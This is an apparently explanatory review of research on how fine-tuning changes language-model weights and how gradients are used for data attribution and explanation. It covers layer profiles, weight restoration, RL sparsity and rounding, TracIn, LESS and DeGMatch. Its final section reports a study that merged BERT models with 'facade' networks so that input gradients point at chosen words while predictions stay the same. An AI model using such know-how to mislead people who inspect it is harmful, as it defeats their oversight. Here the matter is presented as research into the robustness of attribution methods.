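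### Do later layers change more?

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, compared 15 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters before and after fine-tuning, in 240 runs. He measured how their activations changed on 290 fixed inputs, at seven depths from near the input to the last layer. At each depth, he scaled the two sets of activations to the same size, rotated one to match the other as closely as possible, and measured the distance that remained, which can range from 0 to about 1.41. He then fitted a straight line to the seven distances. A positive slope means the activations tend to change more towards the output.

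The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs without the control described below. This is a little less impressive because 38 of these runs froze the lower half of the layers, which almost guarantees a positive slope. A positive slope also doesn't mean that the last layer changed most. When Billa trained Pythia-160m to produce sentence representations, the slope was 0.418, even though the distance peaked at 1.18 at 40 per cent of the depth and was only 0.57 at the last layer.

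Activations also change when the weights of earlier layers change. A change to the weights of layer 2 alters the input to layer 3 and every later layer, so activations could change more in layers closer to the output even if training changed every layer's weights equally.

Billa tested whether the slope came from larger updates in later layers. After each AdamW step, he rescaled every layer's update so that its norm was 0.001 times the norm of the layer's weights, without changing its direction. If a layer's weights have a norm of 50, the rescaled update has a norm of 0.05, so the rescaling multiplies an update with a norm of 0.2 by 0.25 and one with a norm of 0.02 by 2.5. The table gives the slopes for ordinary language modelling (predicting the next token).

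| Model | Slope, standard training | Slope, equalized updates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| OPT-125m | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.174 | 0.265 |

Among the small models, the slope became steeper in GPT-2 and OPT, roughly halved in CodeGen and vanished in Pythia. These results split by design: GPT-2 and OPT pass the output of attention into the feed-forward sublayer, while Pythia and CodeGen feed the same input to both and add the results. When Billa repeated the test on models about ten times as large, the slope was steeper in Pythia than in OPT. He concludes that the difference between designs depends on scale, but with one larger model of each design, it is hard to say how.

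A single slope also hides much of how the distance varies with depth. With equalized updates, GPT-2's distance was 0.254 at the shallowest point, 0.308 at 90 per cent of the depth and 1.07 at the last layer, so nearly all of the slope comes from one jump at the end. Pythia-160m's slope is zero, but its distance rose from 0.373 to 0.956 at 40 per cent of the depth and then fell to 0.479.

Equalizing the updates also changed the models much more overall. Billa chose the 0.001 ratio to give about as much total change as standard training, but at 40 per cent of the depth, Pythia-160m's distance rose from 0.088 to 0.956. The amount of change could therefore explain some of the difference in slope. Rescaling can also amplify noise. When he trained OPT-125m to produce sentence representations, equalization raised the distance at the shallowest point from 0.009 to 1.19. He attributes results like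 this to near-zero gradients in early layers, which made the enlarged updates mostly noise.

AdamW already removes most of the differences in gradient size, so the rescaling mainly removes differences in how steady the gradients are and how large the weights are. The experiment therefore isn't a clean test of gradient size either. Later layers also don't always have larger gradients, as the pretraining results on gradient fan-in showed.

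Billa tested whether the layers that changed most are the best ones to train by putting LoRA adapters either in those layers or in randomly chosen ones, with the same number of trainable parameters. In Mamba, a non-transformer language model, training the most-changed layers gave a lower loss than training random ones in five of six comparisons. In BERT-base, the most-changed layers did worse than random ones on two of three tasks. In masked-word prediction, for example, the loss was 2.440 with the most-changed layers and 2.305 with random ones. Spreading smaller adapters over all layers usually worked best.

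### Undoing the largest changes

Restoring weights to their old values is a more direct way to test whether a model needs the changes that training made. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, did this with LLaMA-3-8B, using questions it had to answer from memory, such as where a person was born or which country a place is in.

To measure the pretrained model's knowledge of each fact, they gave it 21 unfinished sentences, sampled ten completions of each, and counted how often the right answer appeared. They then sorted the facts into five groups, from those the model never completed correctly to those it completed correctly more than three quarters of the time. Finally, they fine-tuned separate copies of the model, each on 240 or 1,920 questions from a single group.

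More training often made the models worse. A copy trained on 1,920 questions about never-completed facts scored about 9 points lower than one trained on 240. With a batch size of eight, 240 questions take only 30 training steps, which suggests that the models mainly needed to learn the expected answer format.

Ye and colleagues ranked every weight by its relative change, |new − old| / |old|, and restored the top-ranked weights to their old values, largest changes first. The table shows the results for models trained on 1,920 questions. The last five columns give test accuracy in per cent, grouped by how often the pretrained model had completed the training facts correctly.

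| Weights restored | Share of summed relative change | Never | Up to 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 45.0 | 52.4 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 55.2 |
| 5% | 82% | 49.9 | 56.0 | 61.1 | 59.7 | 57.3 |
| 20% | 92% | 54.8 | 58.3 | 62.2 | 58.9 | 58.7 |
| 40% | 96–97% | 55.4 | 22.1 | 60.0 | 6.9 | 56.5 |
| 60% | 99% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Restoring 20 per cent of the weights raised all five models' scores by 1.2 to 9.9 points. Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90 per cent of the updates don't add to the model's knowledge. The 90 per cent is a share of the summed relative change in the weights, not of the number of weights.

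Dividing each weight's change by its old value makes the changes look more concentrated in a few weights than they are. Suppose fine-tuning moved all 8 billion weights by the same distance, and their old values followed a bell curve around zero. By a rough calculation, the top 1 per cent of weights would account for about 80 per cent of the summed relative change, and the top 20 per cent for about 94 per cent. The measured shares were 71 and 92 per cent. So restoring "90 per cent of the updates" could mean undoing only about a fifth of the total distance the weights moved, mostly in weights that began near zero. Restoring an equally large random set of weights would show whether the choice of weights matters or whether any partial return to the pretrained model helps.

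The benefit of restoring weights depended on the training data. The model trained on never-completed facts gained up to 10.5 points, compared with 3.4 points for the one trained on the best-known facts. After training on only 240 questions, restoring a fifth of the weights still helped four of the models slightly, but lowered the accuracy of the one trained on the best-known facts from 54.0 to 46.5 per cent. Restoration seems to help most when training has done the most damage.

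These results can't show that the weights left at their new values hold the facts, because the test questions were about facts that weren't in the fine-tuning data. The model must have learned during pretraining nearly all the facts it got right on the test, and fine-tuning could only make them easier or harder to retrieve.

The collapse at 60 per cent doesn't show where the facts are stored either. Restoring more weights brings the model closer to the pretrained one, which completed the best-known facts more than three quarters of the time. Yet the mixed models scored below 2 per cent on average over the five groups of test facts, so they can't have scored much above 8 per cent on that group. The facts were probably still there, but the mixture of old and new weights no longer worked as a question-answering model. Accuracy also collapsed on other tasks. On GSM8K, it rose from 57.7 to 59.6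 per cent when Ye and colleagues restored a tenth of a fine-tuned model's weights, but fell to zero when they restored 40 per cent.

The training questions about never-completed facts are a better guide to new knowledge. After training on 1,920 of them, the model answered 16.6 per cent correctly, compared with 1.8 per cent of test questions about other never-completed facts, so it had learned some of the answers. Restoring the fifth of the weights with the largest relative changes lowered its accuracy on the training questions only to 15.2 per cent, so most of the newly learned answers didn't depend on those weights.

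By contrast, Llama lost most of its accuracy when Zhang and colleagues reset the weights they had identified with their gradient trace. The questions were about fictional people, so Llama could only have learned the answers in fine-tuning. The trace also doesn't rank weights by relative change. Either difference could explain why those weights mattered so much more.

Ye and colleagues also restored whole blocks of four layers. Restoring any block within layers 4 to 27 left accuracy between 53 and 60 per cent for all five training sets, close to the level without restoration. Restoring layers 0 to 3 lowered it to between 2.8 and 21.6 per cent for four of the training sets. But these four layers contained only 13.4 per cent of the changes that the researchers call redundant, which is close to their share of the model's 32 layers. The amount of change in a layer was therefore a poor guide to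 how much accuracy depended on it.

The feed-forward weights accounted for 80.5 per cent of the redundant changes. But they also make up about 81 per cent of the weights in this model's layers, so the changes weren't concentrated there.

### Reinforcement learning and rounding

Supervised fine-tuning changes most weights at least slightly, but reinforcement learning appears to leave most of them unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5 and 96.0 per cent of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6 to 15 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has several hundred billion parameters and is far larger than most models in the gradient literature, 86.0 per cent of the weights were unchanged after more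 than 8,000 training steps.

Almost every matrix had a similar share of the changed weights. The exceptions were in the normalization layers, which hardly changed.

However, whether a weight counts as unchanged depends on the number format. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two to three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Near 0.02, the gap is about 0.00012, so a weight has to move by about 0.00006 before it rounds to the next value. If a training step changes the weight by 0.000001 and the software stores the result in bfloat16, rounding removes the change.

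If the software keeps a more precise copy of the weight, such changes can add up. After 62 steps of 0.000001 in the same direction, the copy has moved far enough to change the stored value. If the steps point in different directions, the stored value may never change. A weight that looks unchanged may therefore have had a gradient at every step.

Mukherjee and colleagues also counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For weights smaller than about 0.002 in magnitude, neighbouring bfloat16 values are less than 0.00001 apart, so this rule can miss real changes. The effect was small for some models but large for others. For one model trained with the PPO algorithm, lowering the threshold to 0.00000001 reduced the share of weights counted as unchanged from 80.8 to 52.5 per cent.

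In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a threshold proportional to the size of each weight, which amounts to checking whether the stored values are identical before and after training. They still found that far more weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning (36 to 92 per cent) than after supervised fine-tuning (0.6 to 18.8 per cent).

They argue that rounding makes the changes look sparser than they are. When they raised the learning rate, which should push more of the small changes past the rounding threshold, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which using float32, a more precise format, for the weights removed most of the sparsity, although the models did no better at their tasks.

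Different learning rates could explain some of the contrast with supervised fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues used a rate of 0.0000005 in their own reinforcement learning runs, while Ye and colleagues used 0.00001 for supervised training. If the gradients stayed steady, Adam would need about 123 steps at the lower rate to change the stored value of a weight near 0.02, but only seven at the higher rate.

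The kind of training data seems to matter too. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91.2 per cent of its weights unchanged, while DPO training on preferred and rejected answers unlike the model's own left only 6.8 per cent unchanged. They suggest that a model needs little change to learn from text it already assigns high probability. Small gradients alone wouldn't explain the unchanged weights under Adam, because the optimizer largely removes the effect of gradient size on the updates. The gradients would also have to be inconsistent from batch to batch, or the learning rate very low.

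Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. They point out that a common training library stores Adam's running averages and sums gradients in float32, and they found that different runs tended to change the same weights. They compared the changed weights in one layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model across five runs with different data and algorithms. In the query matrix, 58 per cent of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43 per cent expected by chance. They conclude that the pretrained model steers the updates towards particular regions.

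Rounding could produce some of this overlap, because it hides fewer changes in small weights. Bfloat16 values are 32 times closer together near 0.0005 than near 0.02. Runs that start from the same model have the same small weights, so they will tend to show changes in the same places even if the true updates are spread evenly. Zhu and colleagues found that visible changes were unusually common in small weights and attribute this to the number format.

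To test whether the structure of the pretrained model caused the overlap between runs, the researchers rotated or rearranged the weights in two layers of a 4-billion-parameter model without changing what it computed. The overlap fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. They regard this as strong causal evidence. But rotating a matrix also changes which of its entries are small, so rounding would hide changes in different places. Repeating the experiment with all the weights stored in float32, and comparing the size of the changes, would better distinguish the two explanations.

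### Retraining only the weights that changed

If rounding hides many small weight changes, the model might depend on them. In an earlier, relevant experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model normally and listed the weights whose stored values had changed. They then retrained the original model with the same data and settings, but set the gradient of every weight not on the list to zero before each update.

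They did this with DPO and with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps. The partly frozen models did at least as well on every test as the fully trained ones. For DPO, average accuracy on five reasoning and mathematics tests rose from 40.3 to 41.9 per cent. For PRIME, average accuracy on MATH500 rose from 69.8 to 72.2 per cent. So the models didn't need the hidden changes in the remaining weights to reach their final accuracy. This fits the float32 result, where keeping the small changes didn't improve performance.

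Mukherjee and colleagues also claim that the second training run produces nearly the same model as the first. The two DPO models agreed on 94.0 per cent of their weights, and the two PRIME models on 90.5 per cent. Much of this agreement is automatic, because the second run froze weights that had hardly changed in the first. If the first DPO run left 81.4 per cent of the weights unchanged, as in the published DPO model of the same size, only about two thirds of the trained weights matched.

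With a looser threshold of 0.0001, all the weights matched. But at such a low learning rate, many weights may never have moved that far from their starting values. The match means little if very few weights of the fully trained model differ from the original by more than 0.0001, so it would help to know how many do.

A random set of weights might work nearly as well, as different sets of channels did in Quélennec and colleagues' image networks. Retraining the model with an equally large random set in each matrix would test this. Zhu and colleagues compared different choices of weights in reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training only the principal weights, the half that contribute most to each matrix's main directions, slowed learning more than training only the other half. Training the small and non-principal weights, about 70 per cent of the total, followed normal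 training closely. So the choice of weights matters, but a good choice can still include most of them.

Even if a model can learn a skill by changing only a small set of weights, those weights need not contain the whole skill, because they may only affect when the model uses abilities it already had. To show that they hold a new ability, a researcher would have to test them without the rest of the pretrained model's knowledge, which is hard because they only work as part of that model.

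### Rankings that change during training

The weights or layers that matter most at the start of fine-tuning may not matter most later. Tian and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this in their experiments, where their method of picking layers worked less well when it kept using the gradient norms from the start.

One likely reason is that a model learns different things at different speeds. Suppose a researcher records the gradient norms of two layers ten times during a run. The first layer helps the model learn the answer format. Its norm is 8 in the first recording and 1 in the other nine, for a total of 17. The second layer helps with the content of the answers, and its norm is 3 every time, for a total of 30. The first layer ranks higher in a snapshot at the start, but lower when the norms are summed over the whole run.

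Changes in the weights can also be temporary. In Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis of a PRIME run, about 20 per cent of the weights ended with new values, and a further 8 per cent received updates that cancelled out by the end. Comparing the first and last versions of the model would therefore miss more than a quarter of the weights that changed at some point, though a comparison made halfway through might include many of them.

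The broad pattern of which weights change can still be stable. Zhu and colleagues compared saved versions of a model after 240, 720 and 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning, looking at one attention block. More weights had changed at each later step, but the same rows of the query matrix and columns of the output matrix kept the highest shares of changed weights. These shares count all changes since the start of training, so some similarity between them is expected. Comparing the changes made between steps 240 and 720 with those made between 720 and 1,200 would be a stricter test.

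Random variation between batches can look like drift in the layer rankings, so researchers should measure it separately. They could compare how much the rankings differ between two batches at the same training step and between batches from different steps. If the rankings differ as much within a step as between steps, the apparent drift could be noise, and averaging over more batches would help. If they differ more between steps, a ranking from a single step describes only one stage of training, even when it is averaged over many batches.

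## Can gradients name the training examples behind a benchmark score?

Researchers also use gradients to look for the training examples that raised a model's benchmark score. A leaked test question would be the most obvious kind, but most right answers probably depend on many texts that state the relevant fact or resemble the question. The usual method compares the gradient of a training example with that of a test question.

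### The effect of one training step

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient of the loss on a test question is (2, 1). One step of plain gradient descent on a training example lowers the test loss by roughly the learning rate times the dot product of the training example's gradient and the test question's gradient. The table shows four training examples, with a learning rate of 0.01.

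| Training example | Gradient | Dot product with (2, 1) | Change in test loss | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 7 | −0.07 | 0.99 |
| B | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−2, 1) | −3 | +0.03 | −0.60 |
| D | (10, −12) | 8 | −0.08 | 0.23 |

Training on A should help with the test question, and training on C should hurt. D has the highest dot product only because its gradient is about five times as long as A's. A ranks first by cosine similarity, which ignores length. The estimate for D is also less reliable, because it relies on the slope staying the same over a longer step.

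For a whole benchmark, a researcher can average the questions' gradients and take the dot product of that average with a training example's gradient. This predicts the change in average loss, not in the benchmark score.

### From one step to a whole training run

Pruthi and colleagues derived TracIn from an ideal version that records how much the loss on the test question falls each time the model trains on an example. If every step uses a single example, these amounts add up to exactly the total fall in the test loss. But this would mean choosing the test question before training and measuring its loss after every step, so TracIn adds up the dot products over saved copies of the model:

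score(A, B) = Σ η_i × g_i(A)·g_i(B),

where g_i is the gradient at the i-th saved copy and η_i is the learning rate at that stage. On a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, the first-order estimate for a single step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss. The sum over a few saved copies is a rougher estimate. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* also calls the ideal version's assumptions, single-example batches and plain gradient descent, unrealistic in practice.

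Pruthi and colleagues mainly tested TracIn by using it to find wrong labels. They mislabelled a tenth of the pictures in CIFAR-10, an image dataset, and ranked every picture by its influence on its own loss. The first fifth of the ranking contained over 80 per cent of the mislabelled pictures, compared with less than 50 per cent for influence functions and another method. But TracIn calculates this influence from the dot product of a picture's gradient with itself, which is the gradient's squared norm, so the ranking only picks out pictures with large gradients. A wrong label produces a large gradient when the model predicts a different label. The result is therefore weak evidence that TracIn can link a training example to a different test question.

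Influence functions estimate what would happen if training had left an example out. Apart from a scale factor, the estimated rise in the test loss is

g(B)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(A),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Suppose H has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the test gradient (2, 1), example A now scores 2 × 3/10 + 1 × 1/1 = 1.6, and example B scores 2 × (−1)/10 + 1 × 2/1 = 1.8. B, which had a dot product of zero, overtakes A. The rest of the training data hold the first weight firmly in place, so removing one example would barely move it.

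Influence functions and TracIn can disagree about repeated information. If a hundred passages state that Canberra is the capital of Australia, leaving one out probably changes nothing, so influence functions should give each passage a score close to zero. TracIn can still give each one a share of the credit. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage, and they point out that influence functions assume training has reached a minimum, which rarely happens with modern models. Influence functions also use the Hessian, H, which would have 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights, so researchers have to approximate it.

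### Choosing training data for a benchmark

LESS adapts TracIn's formula to choose training data. Xia and colleagues started with about 270,000 instruction examples and a few sample questions from each target benchmark. They first ran a warm-up, training LoRA matrices on a random 5 per cent of the data for four epochs and saving a copy after each to compute gradients from. The warm-up also provided Adam's running averages.

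For each copy, they used the saved averages to compute the step Adam would take on every candidate example. They used plain gradients for the benchmark questions, since the method only has to estimate how the loss on them would change. To save space, they multiplied each gradient by a random matrix of 1s and −1s, which reduced it to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving the dot products. They compared directions by cosine, to avoid favouring short answers, and added up the cosines over the four copies, weighted by learning rate. For a benchmark with several subtasks, an example's score was its highest score on any subtask.

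The table compares training on the top 5 per cent with training on a random 5 per cent or on all the data. TyDiQA asks questions about passages in nine languages, and BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | Training data | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| | LESS 5% | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| | all | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | random 5% | 53.4 | 53.0 | 47.0 |
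| | LESS 5% | 54.0 | 54.6 | 50.6 |
| | all | 54.5 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B | random 5% | 60.0 | 56.9 | 54.5 |
| | LESS 5% | 61.8 | 60.3 | 56.0 |
| | all | 60.4 | 57.7 | 53.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine comparisons and training on the full dataset in five. In 2024, this was good evidence that gradients could find useful training data.

The result depended on the warm-up. When Xia and colleagues took gradients from the original LLaMA-2-7B instead, the selected data gave an average score of 46.2, barely above the 46.0 for random data and well below the 49.3 for normal LESS. That version also could not use the Adam correction, which may explain part of the drop. Still, a model's gradients before fine-tuning can poorly predict which examples will help it.

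Gradients from a different model sometimes worked about as well. Data chosen using LLaMA-2-7B's gradients helped Mistral-7B, and data chosen using Pythia-14M's gradients helped much larger Pythia models, although Pythia-14M couldn't do the tasks itself. This suggests that the method partly detects similarities in the data that many models share. The small model's gradients are therefore weak evidence of where the larger models' abilities came from.

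In newer comparisons, the advantage is less clear. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DeGMatch*, compared LESS with other ways of choosing 10,000 mathematics solutions from a pool of 93,733, most of them thousands of tokens long. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection and tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks. The average score was 55.0 per cent with random solutions, 57.0 with LESS and 58.7 with the longest solutions. The longest solutions gave the model about twice as many tokens to learn from as those chosen by LESS, but choosing them doesn't require any gradients.

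### Finding the sentences that state a fact

*Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) tested whether gradients can find the source of a fact. It used sentences from encyclopedia abstracts, each labeled with the facts it states, and short fill-in-the-blank questions about the same facts. For each question, a method had to rank the sentences that state the fact above the others.

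The model was mT5-base. To limit the computation, the researchers ranked a smaller pool of sentences for each question. Each pool contained all the right sentences, the 100 sentences that best matched the question's wording, 100 with the same answer and 100 chosen at random. The researchers compared TracIn, using cosines, with a method based on the model's hidden representations and with BM25, a standard search formula. BM25 doesn't use the model. It counts the words a sentence shares with the question and gives more weight to rare words.

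| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Right sentences found in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.8 | 53.4% |
| TracIn | 53.2 | 42.6% |
| Hidden representations | 51.5 | 41.4% |

The mean reciprocal rank is 100 if a correct sentence always ranks first and 50 if the first correct one always ranks second. Adding TracIn's scores to BM25's gave 79.7, an improvement about as large as the random variation between samples of questions.

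The test favours word matching, since a sentence that states a fact usually shares words with a question about it. A sentence can also state a fact without being the one that taught it to the model. In the main comparison, mT5 had learned the facts from its original pretraining text, which included Wikipedia, and had never trained on these labelled sentences. TracIn therefore estimated how much training on them would have helped.

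TracIn did worse after Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the sentences. On facts the model learned in fine-tuning, TracIn's mean reciprocal rank was 29.5 using the fine-tuned model and 46.9 using the original one, both without a correction for the optimizer. The researchers attribute the drop to saturation, because a model that has learned a fact has almost no gradient left on questions about it. They write that TracIn did much better on facts learned in fine-tuning than on facts learned earlier, but the scores in their table are 29.5 and 29.2, so this comparison doesn't support saturation, though it is still a plausible explanation.

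Including the token that marks the end of an answer had a similarly large effect, lowering TracIn's score from 53.2 to 34.1. Every answer ends with that token, so it probably makes the gradients of unrelated facts more alike.

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) paraphrased the text in their fact-tracing test to reduce the advantage of word matching. They compared LESS, influence functions and other methods on this test, on choosing training data and on finding harmful training examples. No method was best on all three tasks, and simpler methods that don't attempt attribution sometimes did as well or better.

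A test by Jiao and colleagues suggests that attribution methods often respond to style. The researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. The methods did substantially worse when the ordinary data also included similar-looking examples with safe answers, such as refusals of harmful requests.

Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, found an even sharper contrast in a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase 988 fine-tuning examples, then used the cosine similarity between gradients to pick each original from five similar candidates. This worked for 99.3 per cent of the paraphrases. When they kept the paraphrased prompts but had the model write its own answers, the success rate fell to 21.8 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

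The second test is closer to what people want from attribution, which is to explain a model's own output. But failing it doesn't prove that the gradients were wrong, because the model may have based its new answer on other training examples, in which case the original shouldn't rank first. Hinterleitner and colleagues treat passing the first test, finding a paraphrase's original, as necessary but not sufficient for reliable attribution.

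### What long solutions have in common

Two gradients may be highly similar only because of what most examples in a dataset share. Suppose two training examples have the gradients (5, 1) and (5, −1). Their cosine is 0.92, so they look almost interchangeable. Subtracting their average, (5, 0), from each leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

Lee and colleagues found that the gradients of long reasoning traces (solutions written out by a model such as DeepSeek-R1) have a large part in common. They measured how much of the gradients' squared length lies along the average direction, using 4,000 examples of each kind.

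| Training data | Median tokens | Energy along the average direction | Mean cosine with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction examples | 33 | 1.6% | −0.02 |
| Short mathematics solutions | 159 | 10.0% | 0.40 |
| Long reasoning traces | 4,826 | 43.8% | 0.71 |

The short solutions are also mathematical, so the subject alone can't explain the high figure for long traces. When Lee and colleagues shortened the same traces, the share was 3 per cent at 256 tokens, 17 per cent at 1,024 and 42 per cent at 4,096, compared with 46 per cent for the full traces.

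Averaging over tokens could produce much of this increase, because it mainly shrinks the parts of the gradient that differ from token to token. If everything outside the common direction were specific to single tokens, a share of 3 per cent at 256 tokens would grow to about 11 per cent at 1,024 and 33 per cent at 4,096. The measured shares are somewhat higher, perhaps because later parts of a trace have more in common, such as checking steps and restating results.

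To see whether this affects data selection, Lee and colleagues ranked 30,000 solutions by how well their gradients matched those of 50 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. They then repeated the ranking with other mathematics problems whose solutions had similar length and loss. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.86, so most of the ranking didn't depend on AIME. LESS had a similar problem, with its selections for two different mathematics benchmarks sharing an average of about 7,800 of their 10,000 examples.

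The correction first subtracts the average gradient of the candidates, then removes the 50 directions in which the remaining gradients vary most, called principal components. The target gradients go through the same steps before the comparison. Subtracting the average alone left the correlation with the control ranking at 0.87, but removing the 50 directions as well lowered it to 0.28. Removing 50 random directions instead had no noticeable effect.

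So the average direction is only part of the problem, even though it contains much of the energy. The strongest of the 50 directions was closely related to gradient size, and the second strongest to length. But adjusting the gradients or scores for length, loss and size still left a correlation of 0.70 to 0.79. Lee and colleagues don't know what else these directions represent.

The full method, DeGMatch, also restricts the candidates to problems similar to the target and favours examples with larger gradients in the relevant directions. Fine-tuning on its selections gave an average score of 60.7 per cent on the eight benchmarks, 3.7 points higher than LESS and 2.0 points higher than choosing the longest solutions, which used far more tokens.

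The correction accounts for only a small part of this improvement. In a smaller experiment with 3,000 examples and four benchmarks, Lee and colleagues compared versions that ranked candidates only by direction. The average score was 44.9 per cent with the raw gradients, 45.3 after subtracting their average and 45.9 after the full correction. They put the sampling error on each benchmark at roughly one point and trained only one model per selection, so a one-point improvement in the average score could be chance. The correction clearly makes the ranking depend more on the target, but it is less clear how much this improves the trained model.

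### What an example did and what it would do now

Someone who downloads a finished model usually has neither the copies saved during training that TracIn needs nor a way to repeat that training. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue that attribution in this situation should measure how sensitive the finished model is to a training example, rather than how much the example contributed during training.

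To measure this sensitivity, they propose training the finished model a little further, once on all the data and once without the example. Suppose the loss on a test question starts at 0.50 and falls to 0.44 with all the data, but only to 0.47 without the example. The sensitivity is 0.03, the difference between the two further-trained models. Comparing either one with the starting model would mix in the general effect of more training. Because the order of the examples also affects the result, they repeat the procedure with different orders and average the results.

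The dot product of the two gradients is a first-order approximation to this experiment. In tests on tabular, image and text data, Wei and colleagues found that first-order methods were sometimes accurate at first but became less so as the further training continued. The accuracy of influence functions was steadier, but it never matched that of the first-order methods at their best.

Sensitivity and past contribution can be very different. A passage about Canberra may have taught the model Australia's capital early in training. If the model now predicts both the passage and the answer almost perfectly, both gradients are close to zero, and so is their dot product. But a passage the model never saw can have a large dot product with a question the model still gets wrong. For an unseen passage, Pruthi and colleagues interpret the score as the influence the passage would have had if training had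 included it.

The success of LESS and DeGMatch shows that gradient similarity is somewhat useful for predicting which examples will help in a new training run. Gradient similarity doesn't show which examples produced an existing model's score. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of influence "does not permit counterfactual reasoning". To claim that an example raised the score, a researcher would have to repeat the original training without it, using several random seeds, and find that the score falls.

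This is rarely practical for large language models. Jiao and colleagues note that even approximate versions of the test take hundreds of training runs. Leaving out one example at a time could also miss the cause, since other examples may teach the same thing. For a fact such as Australia's capital, it would make more sense to remove every passage that states it and compare the result with that of removing an equal number of similar passages about something else.

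## How can a claim based on gradients be tested?

The direct way to test a claim about training data is to retrain the model without certain examples, but this takes a lot of computation. Testing claims about inputs and weights takes less. Researchers designed most of these tests for input gradients, which measure how an output responds to small changes in pixels or words. Some of the results also apply to the weight gradients recorded during fine-tuning.

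### Randomizing the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what an image network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from last to first, and compared each new map with the original. They also trained small networks on shuffled labels until training accuracy exceeded 95 per cent. These networks had memorized their labels and could only guess on new images, so a map that looks the same for them as for a normally trained network can't explain how images relate to their real labels.

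Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative gradients during backpropagation, gave almost the same maps after the weights were randomized. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced similar pictures. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports a favourable result for gradients, as every method that left backpropagation unmodified responded to randomized weights.

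These tests are easy to pass, because even a meaningless formula would succeed if it used the weights. They can show that a method's results don't depend on what the model learned, but not that the method finds the parts that matter.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and ranking the pixels by absolute score still gave a similar order. When the signs were included, the correlation with the original scores fell to about zero almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the input dominates the product.

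Gradient-times-weight scores could have the same problem, since large weights tend to score higher on every dataset. Suppose we score one set of weights twice, using two unrelated sets of gradients, and all the values follow bell curves around zero. By a rough calculation, the top 1 per cent in each ranking would share about a tenth of their weights. Shuffling the gradients within each matrix and recomputing the scores would show how much overlap the weights alone produce.

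Randomizing the weights is a more informative test of layer profiles. Individual gradients will almost certainly change, but the pattern of gradient norms across layers might not. If an untrained transformer has the same profile on history questions as the trained one, the profile isn't evidence of historical knowledge.

### Different gradients, same predictions

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) built language models with misleading input gradients. They started with BERT models fine-tuned for tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. For each task, they trained a small second network, which they call a facade, to give every answer about the same score while having large gradients on chosen words, such as the first word of the text. They merged the two networks and added their outputs. The merged model gave the same prediction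 as the original for 99 per cent of reviews, and 98 per cent of the time when judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The table shows how often, in per cent, the first word received the highest attribution. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one.

| Task | Gradient, original | Gradient, merged | Integrated Gradients, original | Integrated Gradients, merged |
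|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentiment | 8.3 | 99.5 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Sentence inference | 0.6 | 98.3 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Question answering | 0.5 | 49.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Profession from biography | 5.8 | 97.4 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

A function can have a steep slope without ever changing much. For example, 0.001 × sin(1000x) always stays between −0.001 and 0.001, but its slope at x = 0 is 1. Its average slope between 0 and 1 is less than 0.001, which suggests why averaging gradients along a path helps. But Integrated Gradients, which uses this averaging, still ranked the first word highest in 47.8 per cent of the reviews when Wang and colleagues also trained the original sentiment model to have small gradients.

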